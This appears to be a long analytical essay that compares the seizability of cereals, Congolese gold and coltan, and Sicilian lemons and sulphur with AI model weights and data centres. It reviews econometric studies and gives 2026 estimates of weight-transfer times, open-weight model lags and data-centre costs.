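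### When the crops changed

Societies that grow different crops also differ in many other ways, and statistical controls can't account for all of them. The Columbian Exchange, the transfer of crops between the Americas and the Old World after 1492, allows a better comparison because it changed what people could grow in the same place. Potatoes, cassava and maize went east, while wheat and rice went west. Depending on the local climate, a new crop could raise the highest attainable yield, widen or narrow the yield advantage of cereals over tubers, or do both.

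Mayshar and colleagues follow the territories of 159 present-day countries at intervals of 50 years. In each period, a territory scores 1 if it had a government above the tribal level, 0.75 if it had a chiefdom and 0 if it had neither. Comparing each territory with its own past removes the influence of anything permanent, such as mountains or coastline. Hierarchy increased where the Columbian Exchange had made cereals more productive relative to tubers. Changes in overall land productivity made no difference. Neither patterns of colonization nor trends already under way account for the result.

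This is stronger evidence than the *Atlas* comparison, but it also has gaps. There are no records of what most of these territories planted in each half-century, so the test relates hierarchy to the crops the climate favoured instead of the crops people grew. The hierarchy scale is also too coarse to distinguish a small kingdom from an empire.

Modern yield estimates may be misleading for antiquity, so Mayshar and colleagues worked with the Global Crop Diversity Trust to map where the wild relatives of today's crops can grow. People could have domesticated cereals in places where many grew wild. In AD 450, shortly before the fall of the western Roman Empire, states covered the regions that had wild cereals and no wild roots or tubers. Ancient cities, palaces, temples and pyramids follow the same pattern, most clearly in the Fertile Crescent. The absence of tubers matters because it fits the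 idea that whenever farmers had a decent alternative, they avoided crops that others could take.

The last test uses archaeological sites with radiocarbon dates, 825 from before farming arrived locally and 3,309 from after. After farming arrived, traces of complex societies increased only in areas where farming had probably begun with cereals. Comparing each area before and after farming accounts for archaeologists having dug more in some regions than in others. It accounts less well for the possibility that grain-growing peoples left more to find because they built longer-lasting things, such as granaries.

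### An independent check

Cook, Duprey and colleagues (2023) re-examined the *Ethnographic Atlas* results for the Institute for Replication, which promotes checks of published social science. They reproduced the main table almost exactly using the original data and code. They then changed some of the choices behind the table, one or a few at a time, to see whether the conclusions held.

The table below gives some of their estimates of how many steps of hierarchy cereals add. The p-value is the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if cereals had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The last six rows are variations on the fourth row.

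| Version of the test | Steps added by cereals | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Plain comparison | 0.71 | below 0.001 |
| Crop predicted from climate | 1.17 | 0.001 |
| The same, with continent controls | 0.89 | 0.046 |
| The same, with continent and land productivity controls | 1.06 | 0.056 |
| Fourth row without continent controls | 0.86 | 0.215 |
| Fourth row with the most extreme 3% of cereal advantages capped | 0.63 | 0.147 |
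| Fourth row without societies that had no recorded crop | 1.00 | 0.073 |
| Fourth row with only cereal and tuber societies | 1.26 | 0.098 |
| Fourth row with 107 societies that the original sample left out | 1.18 | 0.034 |
| Fourth row with controls for broad climate zone | 0.42 | 0.580 |

The estimates in the table stay positive, and most stay near one step, but they become much less certain, partly because climate predicts crops less well once the regression includes continent and land productivity. This leaves the method little variation to work with, so it could easily produce such uncertain estimates whether or not there is a real effect. Controls for climate zone weaken the results most, perhaps because they absorb some of the differences in climate that the method relies on. In one version that combines them with a longer list of controls, the cereal effect disappears and land productivity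 has a weak positive effect.

Cook and colleagues also found that, among societies that farmed, those that got more of their food from farming tended to have more hierarchy, whichever crop they grew. This result is closer to the older theory. Mayshar and colleagues had found no such effect, but their comparison group included societies that did not farm.

The two methods also give different results about the level of hierarchy at which cereals matter. When Cook and colleagues compared societies by the crops they actually grew, with controls, cereals made a society more likely to have some authority above the village but no more likely to have a large chiefdom or a state. When they predicted crops from climate, cereals mainly helped societies get beyond a small chiefdom, and only this second pattern concerns the origin of states.

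The replication covers only the *Atlas*, not the Columbian Exchange or the archaeological tests. It is fairly likely that cereals encouraged hierarchy, since several unrelated datasets support this. The claim that productivity had no effect is less certain, because the two causes are so closely correlated that a regression can miss the effect of the weaker one.

### What else stored grain might do

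Even a firm link between cereals and hierarchy would not establish that hierarchy arose because cereals are easy to seize, since several other explanations would also fit. Mayshar and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics don't identify the mechanism and include nothing on bandits.

Large granaries cost less per sack than small ones, so villagers may have pooled their grain and appointed someone to look after it. A common store also insures families against a bad year, but somebody has to decide how to divide it. Grain is easy to transport, which encourages trade, and traders benefit from an authority that keeps the roads safe and settles disputes. Grain also makes conquest more rewarding, because the winners can keep collecting it from the people they defeat.

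The trade explanation has some independent support from economist James Fenske's study of 440 African ethnic groups, which Heldring (2025) discusses in *Historical Government*, a review of research on the origins of states. Groups whose territory spanned more varied environments, and who therefore had more to gain from trade, had more layers of political authority.

These explanations would have different parallels in AI. If rulers arose because pooled storage was efficient, the parallel would be the economies of scale that concentrate chips in a few enormous data centres, and the threat of theft would be irrelevant. If rulers arose because grain made conquest worthwhile, the parallel would be a government or rival seizing those data centres for their future output.

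### Rivers that moved away

In *The Economic Origins of Government*, Allen, Bertazzini and Heldring (2023) tested the more fundamental objection that early governments formed to solve their subjects' shared problems, not to extract from them. The idea comes from Hobbes and Locke, who imagined people giving up some freedom in return for peace or a way to settle disputes. Economists later added the need for public goods such as dykes and canals, which everybody wants but nobody has enough reason to pay for alone.

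Their setting is southern Iraq, where some of the first states appeared. Much of the region was marsh until about 3500 BCE, and people lived on fish, waterfowl and grazing animals. Then it dried out, and by about 3000 BCE farming was possible only close to the rivers. Scott points out that older writers wrongly assumed the region was as dry when farming began as it is today.

Around 2850 BCE a river burst its banks and shifted to a new course. Such shifts follow heavy rain far upstream, in what are now Turkey and Syria, and can finish within weeks. The river's course stayed the same above the breach but moved about 30 to 40 kilometres away below it. Farmers who had lost the river could become nomads, as people in this position usually did, or dig long canals, which required several communities to cooperate.

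Theories of extraction and cooperation give opposite predictions about where states should have formed after a river shifted. A ruler who wanted revenue should have preferred places where the river still ran, because fields without water yield nothing to tax. But if people formed governments to organize canals, new states should have appeared where the river had moved away.

Allen and colleagues divided the plain into five-by-five-kilometre squares and followed them through five archaeological periods, from 3900 to 2700 BCE. They compared squares that lost their river with squares whose access to water did not change, before and after the rivers shifted. Losing the river made a square 14 percentage points more likely to belong to a state, at a time when about 24% of squares did. Nearly all of this increase came from new states rather than the expansion of old ones. Squares that lost the river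 also became 12 points more likely to have a canal, and their nearest city became 11 points more likely to have a defensive wall.

Tribute increased too. The nearest city was 21 percentage points more likely to have left clay tablets, most of which record payments to the government or their redistribution. Allen and colleagues interpret this as payment for services, and the tablets offer some support. Those from after the shift mention the heads of extended families more often and contain the first references to a *lugal*, the head of a ruling family. These early rulers seem to have had little direct power over individuals. They coordinated family heads, who got their own people to do the digging.

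These results call for caution because the regressions cover more than 900 squares but only one river shift, and the study area had only five new states: Abu Salabikh, Nippur, Adab, Umma and Larsa. The archaeological periods average about 240 years, which is too long to tell whether the canals or the rulers came first. An ambitious family could have organized a canal to tax the people who depended on it, and a canal is easier to shut off than a river. The historian Karl Wittfogel argued that states built on irrigation became repressive for much the same reason. Allen and colleagues accept that a government formed by agreement needs some power of enforcement and may later use it against its subjects.

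The study is also more compatible with the cereal hypothesis than the contrast between the theories suggests, because barley was the main staple across the plain and the study therefore compares grain farmers with other grain farmers. Grain could have made it possible to fund a lasting government, while the loss of the river gave people a reason to want one. This might also help explain the long delay between the first cereal farming and the first states.

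Where the cooperative account is right, a job that no single owner can do matters more than the threat to an asset or the need for a protector. The city walls show that protection can itself be such a job. AI developers who could not keep out foreign intelligence services on their own might similarly create or invite a common authority, which would start out as their agent. The Iraqi evidence is only a partial guide to whether it would remain so. Over the 7,000 years to 1950, under many different empires, canals were more likely to appear where rivers had moved away, so rulers apparently continued to provide something in return for what they took.

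### The same crops under different rulers

Schönholzer and Francois (2023), whose study Heldring reviews, tested Carneiro's theory that rulers gain when people have nowhere to flee. They divided the world into squares and measured how much more productive each was than its surroundings. Early states were more common in fertile places surrounded by poor land. They think the poor land both trapped people and raised the benefits of cooperating with neighbours they couldn't avoid.

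Mayoral and Olsson (2024) tested the same theory within ancient Egypt, using records from 2686 to 740 BCE. When rain failed in the lands beyond the Nile valley, leaving the valley became less attractive. According to Heldring, political stability, which Mayoral and Olsson measured by how long rulers stayed in power, rose in these periods. Rulers' position could improve this way without any change in the Egyptians' crops.

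Benati, Guerriero and Zaina (2022), in *The Origins of Political Institutions*, study how palaces and temples divided power in early Mesopotamia. They argue that a milder climate between 2550 and 2350 BCE reduced the palace's need to share power with the temple. If they are right, the limits on a ruler changed depending on whose help he needed, even though the region relied on grain throughout.

Heldring also compares eight societies that scholars commonly count among the first states, using Seshat, a database of historical societies. Egypt had a centralized bureaucracy that collected taxes and conscripted labour. The Harappan state in the Indus valley also stored and redistributed grain, but Seshat's researchers found no real central political authority there. Both had writing and large settlements. Grain may have contributed to the rise of both states, but it did not determine how concentrated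 or coercive their governments would be.

This affects how to read the cereal statistics, because the things they measure (layers of authority, public buildings and ancient cities) are all signs of organization. A large hall may have been a palace or a place for communal meetings. Heldring describes the Alur of Uganda and Congo, whose king mediated disputes and was supposed to bring rain but had no monopoly on force. A count of political layers can give such a king the same score as a tyrant. Heldring's own approach has the opposite bias. He defines a state as a stable community that provides public goods, so a purely predatory regime would barely qualify.

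He also finds that societies did not steadily become more politically complex. At every level of complexity, the societies in his sample were at least as likely to become simpler or disappear as to stay the same or become more complex. Societies with states nearby were less likely to be states themselves, which he takes as a sign that people often knew about centralized rule and chose against it.

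### From crops to a new kind of asset

Comparisons between societies suggest that people who depend on food that others can easily take tend to end up under more layers of authority. The comparisons don't show how quickly this happens, but a region's staple can stay the same for a thousand years, long enough for chiefs, granaries and tax collectors to accumulate around it. A ruler may never have time to build anything around an asset that loses much of its value within a year.

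The size of the effect doesn't transfer to AI either. A step on the *Atlas* scale is the difference between, for example, a large chiefdom and a state. The countries where the leading AI developers work are already at the top of that scale, so the relevant change would be in how much control an existing government has over one industry, which none of the datasets measures.

Most farmers in these samples also had no independent courts and no elections to remove a ruler. They could sometimes run away, but they could not move their fields to a competing jurisdiction. AI companies can turn to courts, voters and foreign governments, though not equally in every country. Egyptian rulers lasted longer when their subjects had nowhere better to go, which suggests that such alternatives matter. A correlation from societies that mostly lacked these limits on rulers may therefore overstate the effect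 of easily seized assets where such limits work.

The hardest problem is that grain is more exposed than cassava to both thieves and tax collectors, so we cannot tell from comparing the two crops which kind of exposure led to hierarchy. This matters for AI because thieves and tax collectors mostly want different AI assets. To separate the two effects, researchers need to compare goods that differ in how easily their owners can hide them, in places where the same armed groups might take either, as with coltan and gold in eastern Congo.

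## Natural experiments: minerals in Congo, lemons and sulphur in Sicily

The government of the Democratic Republic of the Congo has had little control over large parts of the country's east since the 1990s. Militias, foreign-backed rebels and army officers working for their own profit have taxed people there instead. The region produces gold and coltan, an ore used in electronics. Miners can hide gold but not coltan, so economists can see whether armed groups treat the two differently.

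Nineteenth-century Sicily is a similar case. Its exports of lemons and sulphur boomed while the police were too weak to protect growers and mine owners, and the Mafia emerged in the same period.

### Sacks of coltan and grams of gold

A coltan miner can dig about 20 kilograms a day. Porters carry the ore in sacks of up to 75 kilograms to the village that serves the mine, on average a ten-hour walk away. The roads are so poor that the ore usually leaves the area by plane. An armed group can tax coltan by blocking the path and inspecting the sacks. A gold miner finds ten grams a day at most, and many miners swallow their gold and sell it in a distant city. Only expensive X-ray equipment would reveal the swallowed gold.

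Sanchez de la Sierra compiled a year-by-year history of 239 villages and their 411 mines, starting in 1995. Official statistics did not cover what armed groups did there, so his ten surveyors spent a week in each village. They interviewed six to eight households in private. They also trained local elders and mining experts to reconstruct the village's past. At the end of the week, they compared the two sets of accounts and corrected them.

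Coltan and gold each had a price boom during these years. In 2000, coltan processors rushed to buy the mineral ahead of the Christmas release of Sony's PlayStation 2, and its price rose from $90 to $590 per kilogram before collapsing at the end of the year. The price of gold rose sharply after 2006 as investors looked for a safe investment, and by 2012 it was up to six times what it had been before the boom.

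Sanchez de la Sierra tested whether armed groups changed their behaviour more in places that had the mineral whose price was rising. He used American prices because armed groups could influence local ones and villagers remembered local prices poorly. Congo produced less than 0.1% of the world's gold, too little to affect the world price. It had about 12% of the coltan market in 2000, but demand caused that year's boom.

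The table below converts his estimates to a sixfold price rise, roughly the size of both booms at their peak. It gives the change in the yearly probability of each outcome, in percentage points. "Unclear" means the estimate could easily be due to chance.

| Outcome | Coltan price rises sixfold | Gold price rises sixfold |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on the village or its mines | +36 | −11 (unclear) |
| Armed group taxes output at the mine | +11 | −7 (unclear) |
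| Armed group charges miners an entry fee | +2 (unclear) | +7 (weak evidence) |
| One armed group controls the mine | +13 | +9 (unclear) |
| Armed group protects the mine | +11 | +9 (unclear) |
| One armed group controls the village | +7 (unclear) | +22 |
| Armed group protects the village | +4 (unclear) | +27 |

When coltan became more valuable, armed groups fought over the mines, and the winners stayed to tax and guard them. They did so mainly near airstrips, where traders could ship the ore out. The gap between coltan mines and other mines took three to six years to close, long after the world price had collapsed. Local traders thought the drop in price was temporary and kept stockpiling.

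When gold became more valuable, armed groups settled in the villages where miners' families lived and spent their income. They sold work permits to miners and taxed the food markets, which took more organization than running a roadblock. Comparing each armed organization with itself over time, Sanchez de la Sierra found that a sixfold rise in the gold price made an organization about 16 percentage points more likely to run a tax administration in a gold village, and about 13 points more likely to run a court. The same rise in the coltan price made both about 14 points less likely in coltan villages. He explains the coltan result by the groups' limited staff, who brought in more money at a roadblock by the mine than as clerks in the village.

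Some of these administrations were elaborate. By September 2017, the armed group NDC-R had 2,377 fighters and administrators and taxed 38,480 adults in 108 villages. It took a census in each village, audited taxpayers and issued tokens as proof of payment. It also charged businesses a 10% tax on turnover, a rate it chose to compete with the government's.

Sanchez de la Sierra sees a parallel in the history of European taxation. England got most of its revenue from foreign trade, which customs officers could tax easily, whereas France had to tax many small inland transactions and built a larger administration to do so.

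The coltan and gold booms came at different times and involved different armed groups, which weakens the comparison between the two minerals. Militias and outside rebels dominated during the coltan boom, when army officers were largely absent. Officers were much more common by the gold boom, and they account for much of the move into gold villages. Some of the difference between coltan and gold may therefore be a difference between rebels and soldiers. This problem affects the results on tax administrations less, since they become stronger when Sanchez de la Sierra excludes the army.

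### Which rulers left people better off

Sanchez de la Sierra measured household welfare with an index of cattle purchases, marriages and migration into the village. Marriages are a useful sign of welfare because the groom's family has to pay a costly bride price. The index was 0.24 standard deviations higher under a militia and 0.32 higher under army officers than in other villages and years, but it was no different under armed groups from outside the area.

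Armed groups may prefer villages that are already doing well, which would make their rule look better for villages than it is. Under a peace agreement in 2003, militias and the largest outside group, the RCD, left most of the villages they held, and local prosperity probably had little to do with the timing. Sanchez de la Sierra used these departures to estimate the effect of each ruler. He found that militias raised the index by 0.71 standard deviations and that the RCD again had no clear effect. He could not test the army this way, so the result for army officers is less certain. In his 2017 summary of the research, he credited only militias.

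The gains came from regional militias, which had spread beyond their home villages. Militias formed by the villagers themselves had no clear effect, perhaps because they were too weak to protect anyone. This does not fit well with the idea that local rulers govern better because they care about their neighbours, which is similar to an assumption in the paper's model. Popularity does not explain who benefited either, since surveyed households said that only 20% of regional militias had been legitimate rulers, compared with 17% of outside groups, 69% of army units and 75% of village militias.

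An armed group can develop many of the institutions of a state, including a tax administration, without making its subjects any richer. Outside groups ran a tax administration in 68% of the years in which they controlled a village, while army officers did so in only 16% of theirs.

### Rebels who could no longer tax

The price booms changed how much armed groups could collect, but they also attracted rivals, which made it less certain that any group would still be there to collect the next year. *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2024) studies a military operation that ended one group's ability to tax, in order to isolate the effect of how long a group expects to stay.

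The group was the FDLR, Hutu-led rebels from Rwanda. From 2005 they controlled most of Basile, a remote district of South Kivu surrounded by forest. The average household paid them about $65 a year, probably between 7% and 11% of its income. In return, households got some security, since armed groups attacked these villages about half as often as others. In one area, the village chiefs had asked the FDLR for guards, and it sent five or six fighters to each village, rotating them weekly. The FDLR also pillaged villages it did not control.

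In 2009, about 22,000 Congolese soldiers and 8,000 United Nations troops moved against at most 4,000 FDLR fighters in Operation Kimia II. The rebels left the villages of Basile without a fight and set up camps in the forest. The army took over most of the villages but kept too few soldiers there to protect them. The government had agreed to the operation as a concession to Rwanda over a conflict in another province, so events in Basile are unlikely to have caused the operation.

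Before the operation, the FDLR attacked about 7% of these villages in a given year. Afterwards the yearly chance of an attack rose by 24 percentage points. Pillage accounts for about 90% of the increase. There was no such rise in villages that other armed groups had controlled. A villager told the researchers in 2013 that armed groups pillage when they do not control a village for long, because "there is nothing for them to save".

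Henn and colleagues considered whether the rebels attacked to retake territory, punish collaborators or make up for lost income. The rebels mostly came at night, avoided the army and robbed the richer households, which village informants had pointed out to them. Of 51 attacks that former FDLR fighters described, 42 were for pillage. Rebels who wanted to retake territory or punish collaborators would have attacked soldiers or the families of officials and chiefs. The attacks also increased only where the rebels could no longer collect regularly. If lost income had driven them to steal, they should have robbed villages everywhere.

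The researchers also estimated how long a group must expect to stay for taxing to earn more than pillaging. An average raid brought in goods worth about $5,500. Taxing a village brought in about $17,900 a year, or $1,490 a month, so a group that could tax for more than 3.7 months would earn more by taxing than by raiding. The estimate is rough because it assumes a group does only one or the other and ignores the risks of both.

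The period is short partly because raiders could take only what they, or often the villagers they kidnapped, could carry into the forest. An average raid cost each household only about $20. If a single theft captured most of an asset's value, as copying a file can, a taker would need to expect a much longer stay for restraint to be more profitable than theft.

The operation reduced taxes and thefts by a combined total of about $24 a year per household, and the remaining taxes went mostly to state officers, who collected them informally. But the yearly chance that a village suffered kidnappings rose by 23 percentage points, and the chance that it suffered rapes rose by 12. The attacks continued for four or five years, until the army had enough control to prevent them and the rebels moved to other provinces.

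Henn and colleagues compared this with the 2003 peace agreement, which gave rebels positions in the national army in exchange for their territory. The share of affected villages held by armed groups covered by the agreement fell from about 90% to less than 10% in three years, and violence there fell. In the longer run, though, new armed groups formed and former rebels mutinied, apparently because they had learned that threatening the government could win them jobs. The agreement involved other groups at another time, so the comparison is loose.

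*On the Ends of the State*, an earlier version of the study by Sánchez de la Sierra, Henn and colleagues, concluded that armed groups refrain from arbitrary theft "if, and only if" they can expect to keep collecting for a long time. That conclusion is too strong to draw from one operation against one rebel group. The evidence does support a narrower version of Olson's argument, that a settled ruler who loses his tax base but keeps his weapons is likely to turn to robbery. A government that drives out one protector therefore needs to be able to replace him.

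### Lemons and the men who guarded them

Sicilians grew lemons mainly for decoration and perfume until the British navy began giving sailors lemon juice to prevent scurvy. Between 1795 and 1814 the navy issued 1.6 million gallons of it, much of it from Mediterranean fruit. Demand kept growing, and by the mid-1880s New York was receiving 2.5 million cases of Italian citrus a year, mostly from Palermo. The historian John Dickie estimates that citrus earned more than 60 times the island's average profit per hectare.

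Growers had little protection from the law. Feudal lords had kept order with their own armed men until a reform abolished feudalism in 1812, and neither the Bourbon kings nor the Italian state that replaced them in 1861 managed to keep order afterwards. Estate managers hired private guards, often former bandits who could persuade their old companions to leave the estate alone. The bandits then targeted landowners who could not afford a guard and made them pay to get their goods and livestock back.

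In *Origins of the Sicilian Mafia*, Dimico, Isopi and Olsson (2017) argue that lemons were especially suited to this kind of protection. A thief could pick a few hundred ripe lemons on a dark night much more easily than harvest wheat. Growers built high walls and kept dogs, but the groves remained vulnerable. A new grove also needed expensive irrigation and took six to eight years to become fully productive, so unlike the farmers in the cereal model, an owner who faced threats could not simply switch to another crop.

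Mafiosi also acted as middlemen between growers and exporters, who did not trust each other and could not rely on the courts. When they agreed on a sale, someone placed a fruit on top of the gate to show that the grove was under Mafia protection. Protection easily became extortion. In 1872 a landowner near Palermo, Dr Galati, wrote that a "man of honor" was using violence to make him sell his lemon grove.

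To test the link, Dimico and colleagues used a parliamentary inquiry from the 1880s that asked local judges about the most common crime in their district and its causes. Judges in 51 of 143 towns named the Mafia. Citrus growing made this about 20 percentage points more likely, after accounting for other crops, sulphur mining and landholding patterns. None of the other crops had a consistent effect.

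Because the Mafia might itself have influenced what people grew, they also predicted citrus growing from the length of the frost-free season, since a few minutes near freezing can kill the fruit. This gave a larger estimate of 54 percentage points. The estimate assumes that frost has no other connection with the Mafia, which is debatable because mild places tend to be near the coast, where ports and trade might have attracted racketeers anyway. The judges' answers are also a crude measure, since the Mafia could be active in a town where another crime was more common.

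### Sulphur and a disagreement about causes

In 1883 the police arrested more than 200 members of the Brotherhood of Favara, the first documented organization of the Mafia type. Of the 107 convicted, 72 worked in the sulphur industry. Buonanno, Durante and colleagues (2015), in *Poor Institutions, Rich Mines*, argue that this was part of a wider pattern in which a boom in a valuable resource, when the law is weak, creates both demand for private protection and opportunities for extortion.

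British and French factories needed sulphur for chemicals, and Sicily had large deposits close to the surface. At one point in the 1890s, it produced 83% of the world's supply. Miners were usually paid once a week, so each had to guard a growing pile of ore worth several days' wages. Boys of 10 to 15 helped move and protect the ore, and the miners generally settled disputes with violence. Mine owners needed protection too, both at the mines and on the road to the ports.

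Buonanno and colleagues compared 285 municipalities using a map published in 1900 by Antonino Cutrera, a former police official who graded the Mafia's strength in each from 0 to 3. In a plain comparison, municipalities with 30 more sulphur mines scored one grade higher on average. Within the same administrative department, where the courts and police were similar, a one-grade difference went with about 45 more mines. These effects are modest, since only about one municipality in six had any mines, but they remained after controls for crops, terrain, roads and population.

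Before 1800, towns with sulphur grew no faster than towns without it. This makes it less likely that the two groups differed in some important way before the boom.

The two Sicilian studies disagree about which export helped the Mafia. Buonanno and colleagues found an effect of sulphur but no sign that land suited to citrus had more Mafia activity, while Dimico and colleagues found an effect of lemons but no consistent effect of sulphur. Their data may explain part of the disagreement. Buonanno and colleagues prefer Cutrera's map because one person graded every town, whereas frightened or corrupt judges might have kept quiet about the Mafia. Dimico and colleagues prefer the judges' answers because the Mafia had nearly 20 more years to spread before Cutrera drew his map. But each team also tried the other's main source and still found an effect of its own commodity, so the choice of controls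 must matter too. It is safer to conclude that export booms helped the Mafia than that either lemons or sulphur created it.

*Weak States* (Acemoglu, De Feo and De Luca, 2020) found a further reason for the Mafia's spread in the 1890s. Landowners and politicians used it to fight socialist peasant organizations, which had become strong in areas hit by a severe drought in 1893. Employers can use hired violent men for more than protection against theft. These landowners wanted help resisting their own workers' demands, a motive that has little to do with how easily thieves could take a crop.

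### What hiding an asset changes

Unlike grain and cassava, gold and coltan partly separate what attracts thieves from what attracts tax collectors. Gold is the better target for a thief because a small packet is valuable and easy to hide. Coltan is easier to tax because a collector can wait by the path and count sacks. In Congo, attacks increased with the price of coltan but not of gold. The fighting seems to have been mainly over places where the winner could collect taxes regularly.

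The Congo evidence counts against the simplest version of the argument about AI, in which theft comes first and a protector follows. An asset can attract an armed ruler because it is easy to tax, even if it is hard to steal in large quantities. The evidence is not decisive, since the coltan boom happened during a war and most of the gold boom came after it. Sicily is less helpful on this point, because the Mafia took an interest in both lemons, which were easy to steal, and sulphur, which was heavy.

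Gold miners could hide their output but not their families, their homes or the food they bought. Rulers still came, but the ease of hiding gold affected where they settled and what they taxed. Cassava protected farmers better, because a family could eat it without first trading it for something more visible.

Model weights are more like gold in this respect, because a developer can hide the file but not the business around it. Data centres are more like coltan mines. The Congolese evidence suggests that a government relying on a levy on AI chips would need only a small administration, while one that wanted to control how people use models would have to watch many more people and transactions.

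### Why AI companies are different

All the armed groups in these studies moved into places where the police and courts hardly functioned. Buonanno and colleagues make weak law enforcement a condition of their argument, so the argument gives no reason to expect a new mafia around data centres in a country where law enforcement is effective. An American developer can call the police if it is threatened, and it can hire guards from a firm that is itself subject to the law. The comparison works better for theft by foreign intelligence services, because the police and courts in the developer's country can rarely act against them.

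A functioning state also has the tax administration that Congolese armed groups had to build from nothing. The difference between gold and coltan may therefore matter less for such a state's ability to raise revenue than for its ability to control the asset itself.

AI companies are far richer than Congolese miners or most Sicilian growers and can pay for much of their own security, but wealth alone did not protect Sicilian landowners. In the study of lemons, the Mafia was about 25 percentage points more likely to be present where large plantations were common. Estates could afford guards, but nobody could stop the guards from working with the bandits. How much a company gains from hiring its own guards depends on whether it can dismiss them and take them to court.

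AI companies can also threaten to move abroad, even if moving would be costly. The villagers of Basile had few such choices, and they had no say when their rulers changed from tax collectors to robbers.

Unlike model weights, gold, coltan, lemons and sulphur can't be copied, so an owner loses whatever a thief takes. We therefore can't learn from Congo or Sicily how much owners would pay a protector if they would still have their asset after a theft, or how they would judge whether the protection had worked.

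## Measurements: how weights and compute compare with grain and minerals

Armed groups in Congo treated gold and coltan differently, partly because miners could hide gold but not coltan. Weights and compute differ in a similar way. As of late 2026, there are enough figures to compare them on the six questions about appropriability, which range from how easily a taker can carry the asset away to how fast it loses value.

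### How long it takes to copy a model

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A network line that carries 10 billion bits a second would move it in a little over 13 minutes.

Some current models are about this size and some are larger. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) rates Amazon Ergo as the best American open-weight model. It has 1.1 trillion weights, so transferring it at one byte per weight would take about 15 minutes. The best open-weight model from any country is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it has 3 trillion weights, so it would take 40 minutes. It would take 80 minutes at two bytes per weight and 20 at half a byte. Even a private model ten times as large as Kimi would take less than seven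 hours at one byte per weight.

These times cover only the transfer, not the difficulty of reaching the file. But they mean that the file's size gives its owner almost no protection. Porters carry coltan out of the mine in heavy sacks, whereas three terabytes fit on a pocket-sized drive.

### What a copy needs in order to be worth anything

A thief needs hardware to run a stolen model. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, puts the price of a rack of 72 current Nvidia chips at about $4 million. One such rack would hold the few dozen chips needed to run a single copy. Including cooling, the rack uses as much electricity as about 145 American households. A laboratory or an intelligence service could supply that much without attracting much notice.

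Selling the model to the public is a much bigger undertaking. Seven thousand chips would fill nearly 100 racks, cost about $400 million and draw about 17 megawatts. Many existing data centres couldn't take these racks without extensive rebuilding, because each draws about 142 kilowatts, while older racks drew only 5 to 10.

Skilled staff can keep a copied model competitive for longer. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came out in July. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the best private models when Moonshot published it, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. A thief would need a capable research team to improve a stolen model in the same way. Otherwise, the model would stay the same while others improved.

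Someone who steals model weights still has to buy or rent chips to run them, whereas someone who seizes a data centre can download an open-weight model for free and run it there the same day.

### How fast a model loses its lead

Raschka measures the gap between open-weight and private models in days. For each open-weight model, he counts back from the date anyone could download it to the date the public could first use a private model that scored as well. His scores come from an index the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, and the model's score matched that of a model Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. By December 3 no better open-weight model had appeared, so the gap had grown to 93 days.

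Other well-known releases were two to six months behind. Meta's Llama 3.1 trailed by 71 days, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 by 130 and Amazon Ergo by 175. Raschka notes that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. A thief who copied a model before its release would therefore have more time to use it.

The lead lasts longer in cybersecurity, which interests governments more than most other skills. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model on its cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the best private models of six to seven months earlier. It warned that some scores came from only a few tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used different tests on slightly older models and found a gap of four to seven months. The institute had measured a gap of six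 to ten months through most of 2025, so this lead may be shrinking too.

Such short leads make a stolen copy of a model worth less than control of its developer. Suppose the advantage of having a model falls steadily from its full value at release to nothing when anyone can download an equally good one. If that takes three months, a copy stolen on release day is worth one and a half months of the full advantage. Someone who controls the developer also gets every new model. If new models come often enough to keep the advantage close to its full value, a year of control is worth nearly 12 months of it, about eight times as much as the copy. In cybersecurity, where the lead is six and a half months, the ratio is a little under four. If leads lasted ten years, one copy would be worth as much as five years of control, and a thief would have little reason to want more than the copy.

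A thief who could steal each new model would do as well as the controller, but he would have to get in every time, while a government with authority over the company only has to ask for each one. The calculation depends on the company continuing to produce good models after the takeover, which it may not do if its researchers leave.

Short leads also discourage hoarding, because a stolen model that has lost its lead will not regain it. Congolese traders holding coltan could hope that its price would recover.

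A stolen model still works as well as it did on the day of the theft. In an offline test that Epoch AI described in November 2026, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, even though the best private models were well ahead of it. A government that worries about misuse therefore has a reason to guard a model whose commercial lead is nearly over, until an equally dangerous model is free to download.

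### The size and cost of the largest sites

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., February 2024) argues that compute is a good place for governments to intervene in AI because authorities can detect it, exclude people from it and count it, and because only a few companies supply it. A ruler who wanted revenue or obedience would value compute for the same reasons. Sastry and colleagues wanted to make AI safer, and they listed the concentration of power among the risks of their proposal.

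Most of the argument has become stronger since then, because the largest sites have grown. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) follows the construction of a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by SpaceX's AI division. Builders began clearing land in February 2025. By June 2026 the site had the computing power of 1.1 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of measurement. By the end of November the figure was nearly 1.5 million, according to Epoch AI, and the computing equipment could draw 1,246 megawatts, compared with the roughly 800 megawatts that the city of San Diego uses on average.

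At Epoch AI's standard rate of $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, Colossus 2 would have cost about $47 billion. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a one-gigawatt campus costs $41 billion, but his gigawatt includes power for cooling, so his figure is more than a third higher than Epoch AI's on the same basis.

Data centers are getting larger. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) projects that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin will reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

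About two-thirds of the cost of a 200-megawatt campus is in computing equipment, which a taker could remove by lorry. Van Nieuwerburgh breaks down the cost into $5.6 billion for this equipment, $2.2 billion for the facility and $0.4 billion for extra power infrastructure. The taker would have to move about 1,170 racks, though, and would need another building with the right cooling and a 200-megawatt power supply to run them.

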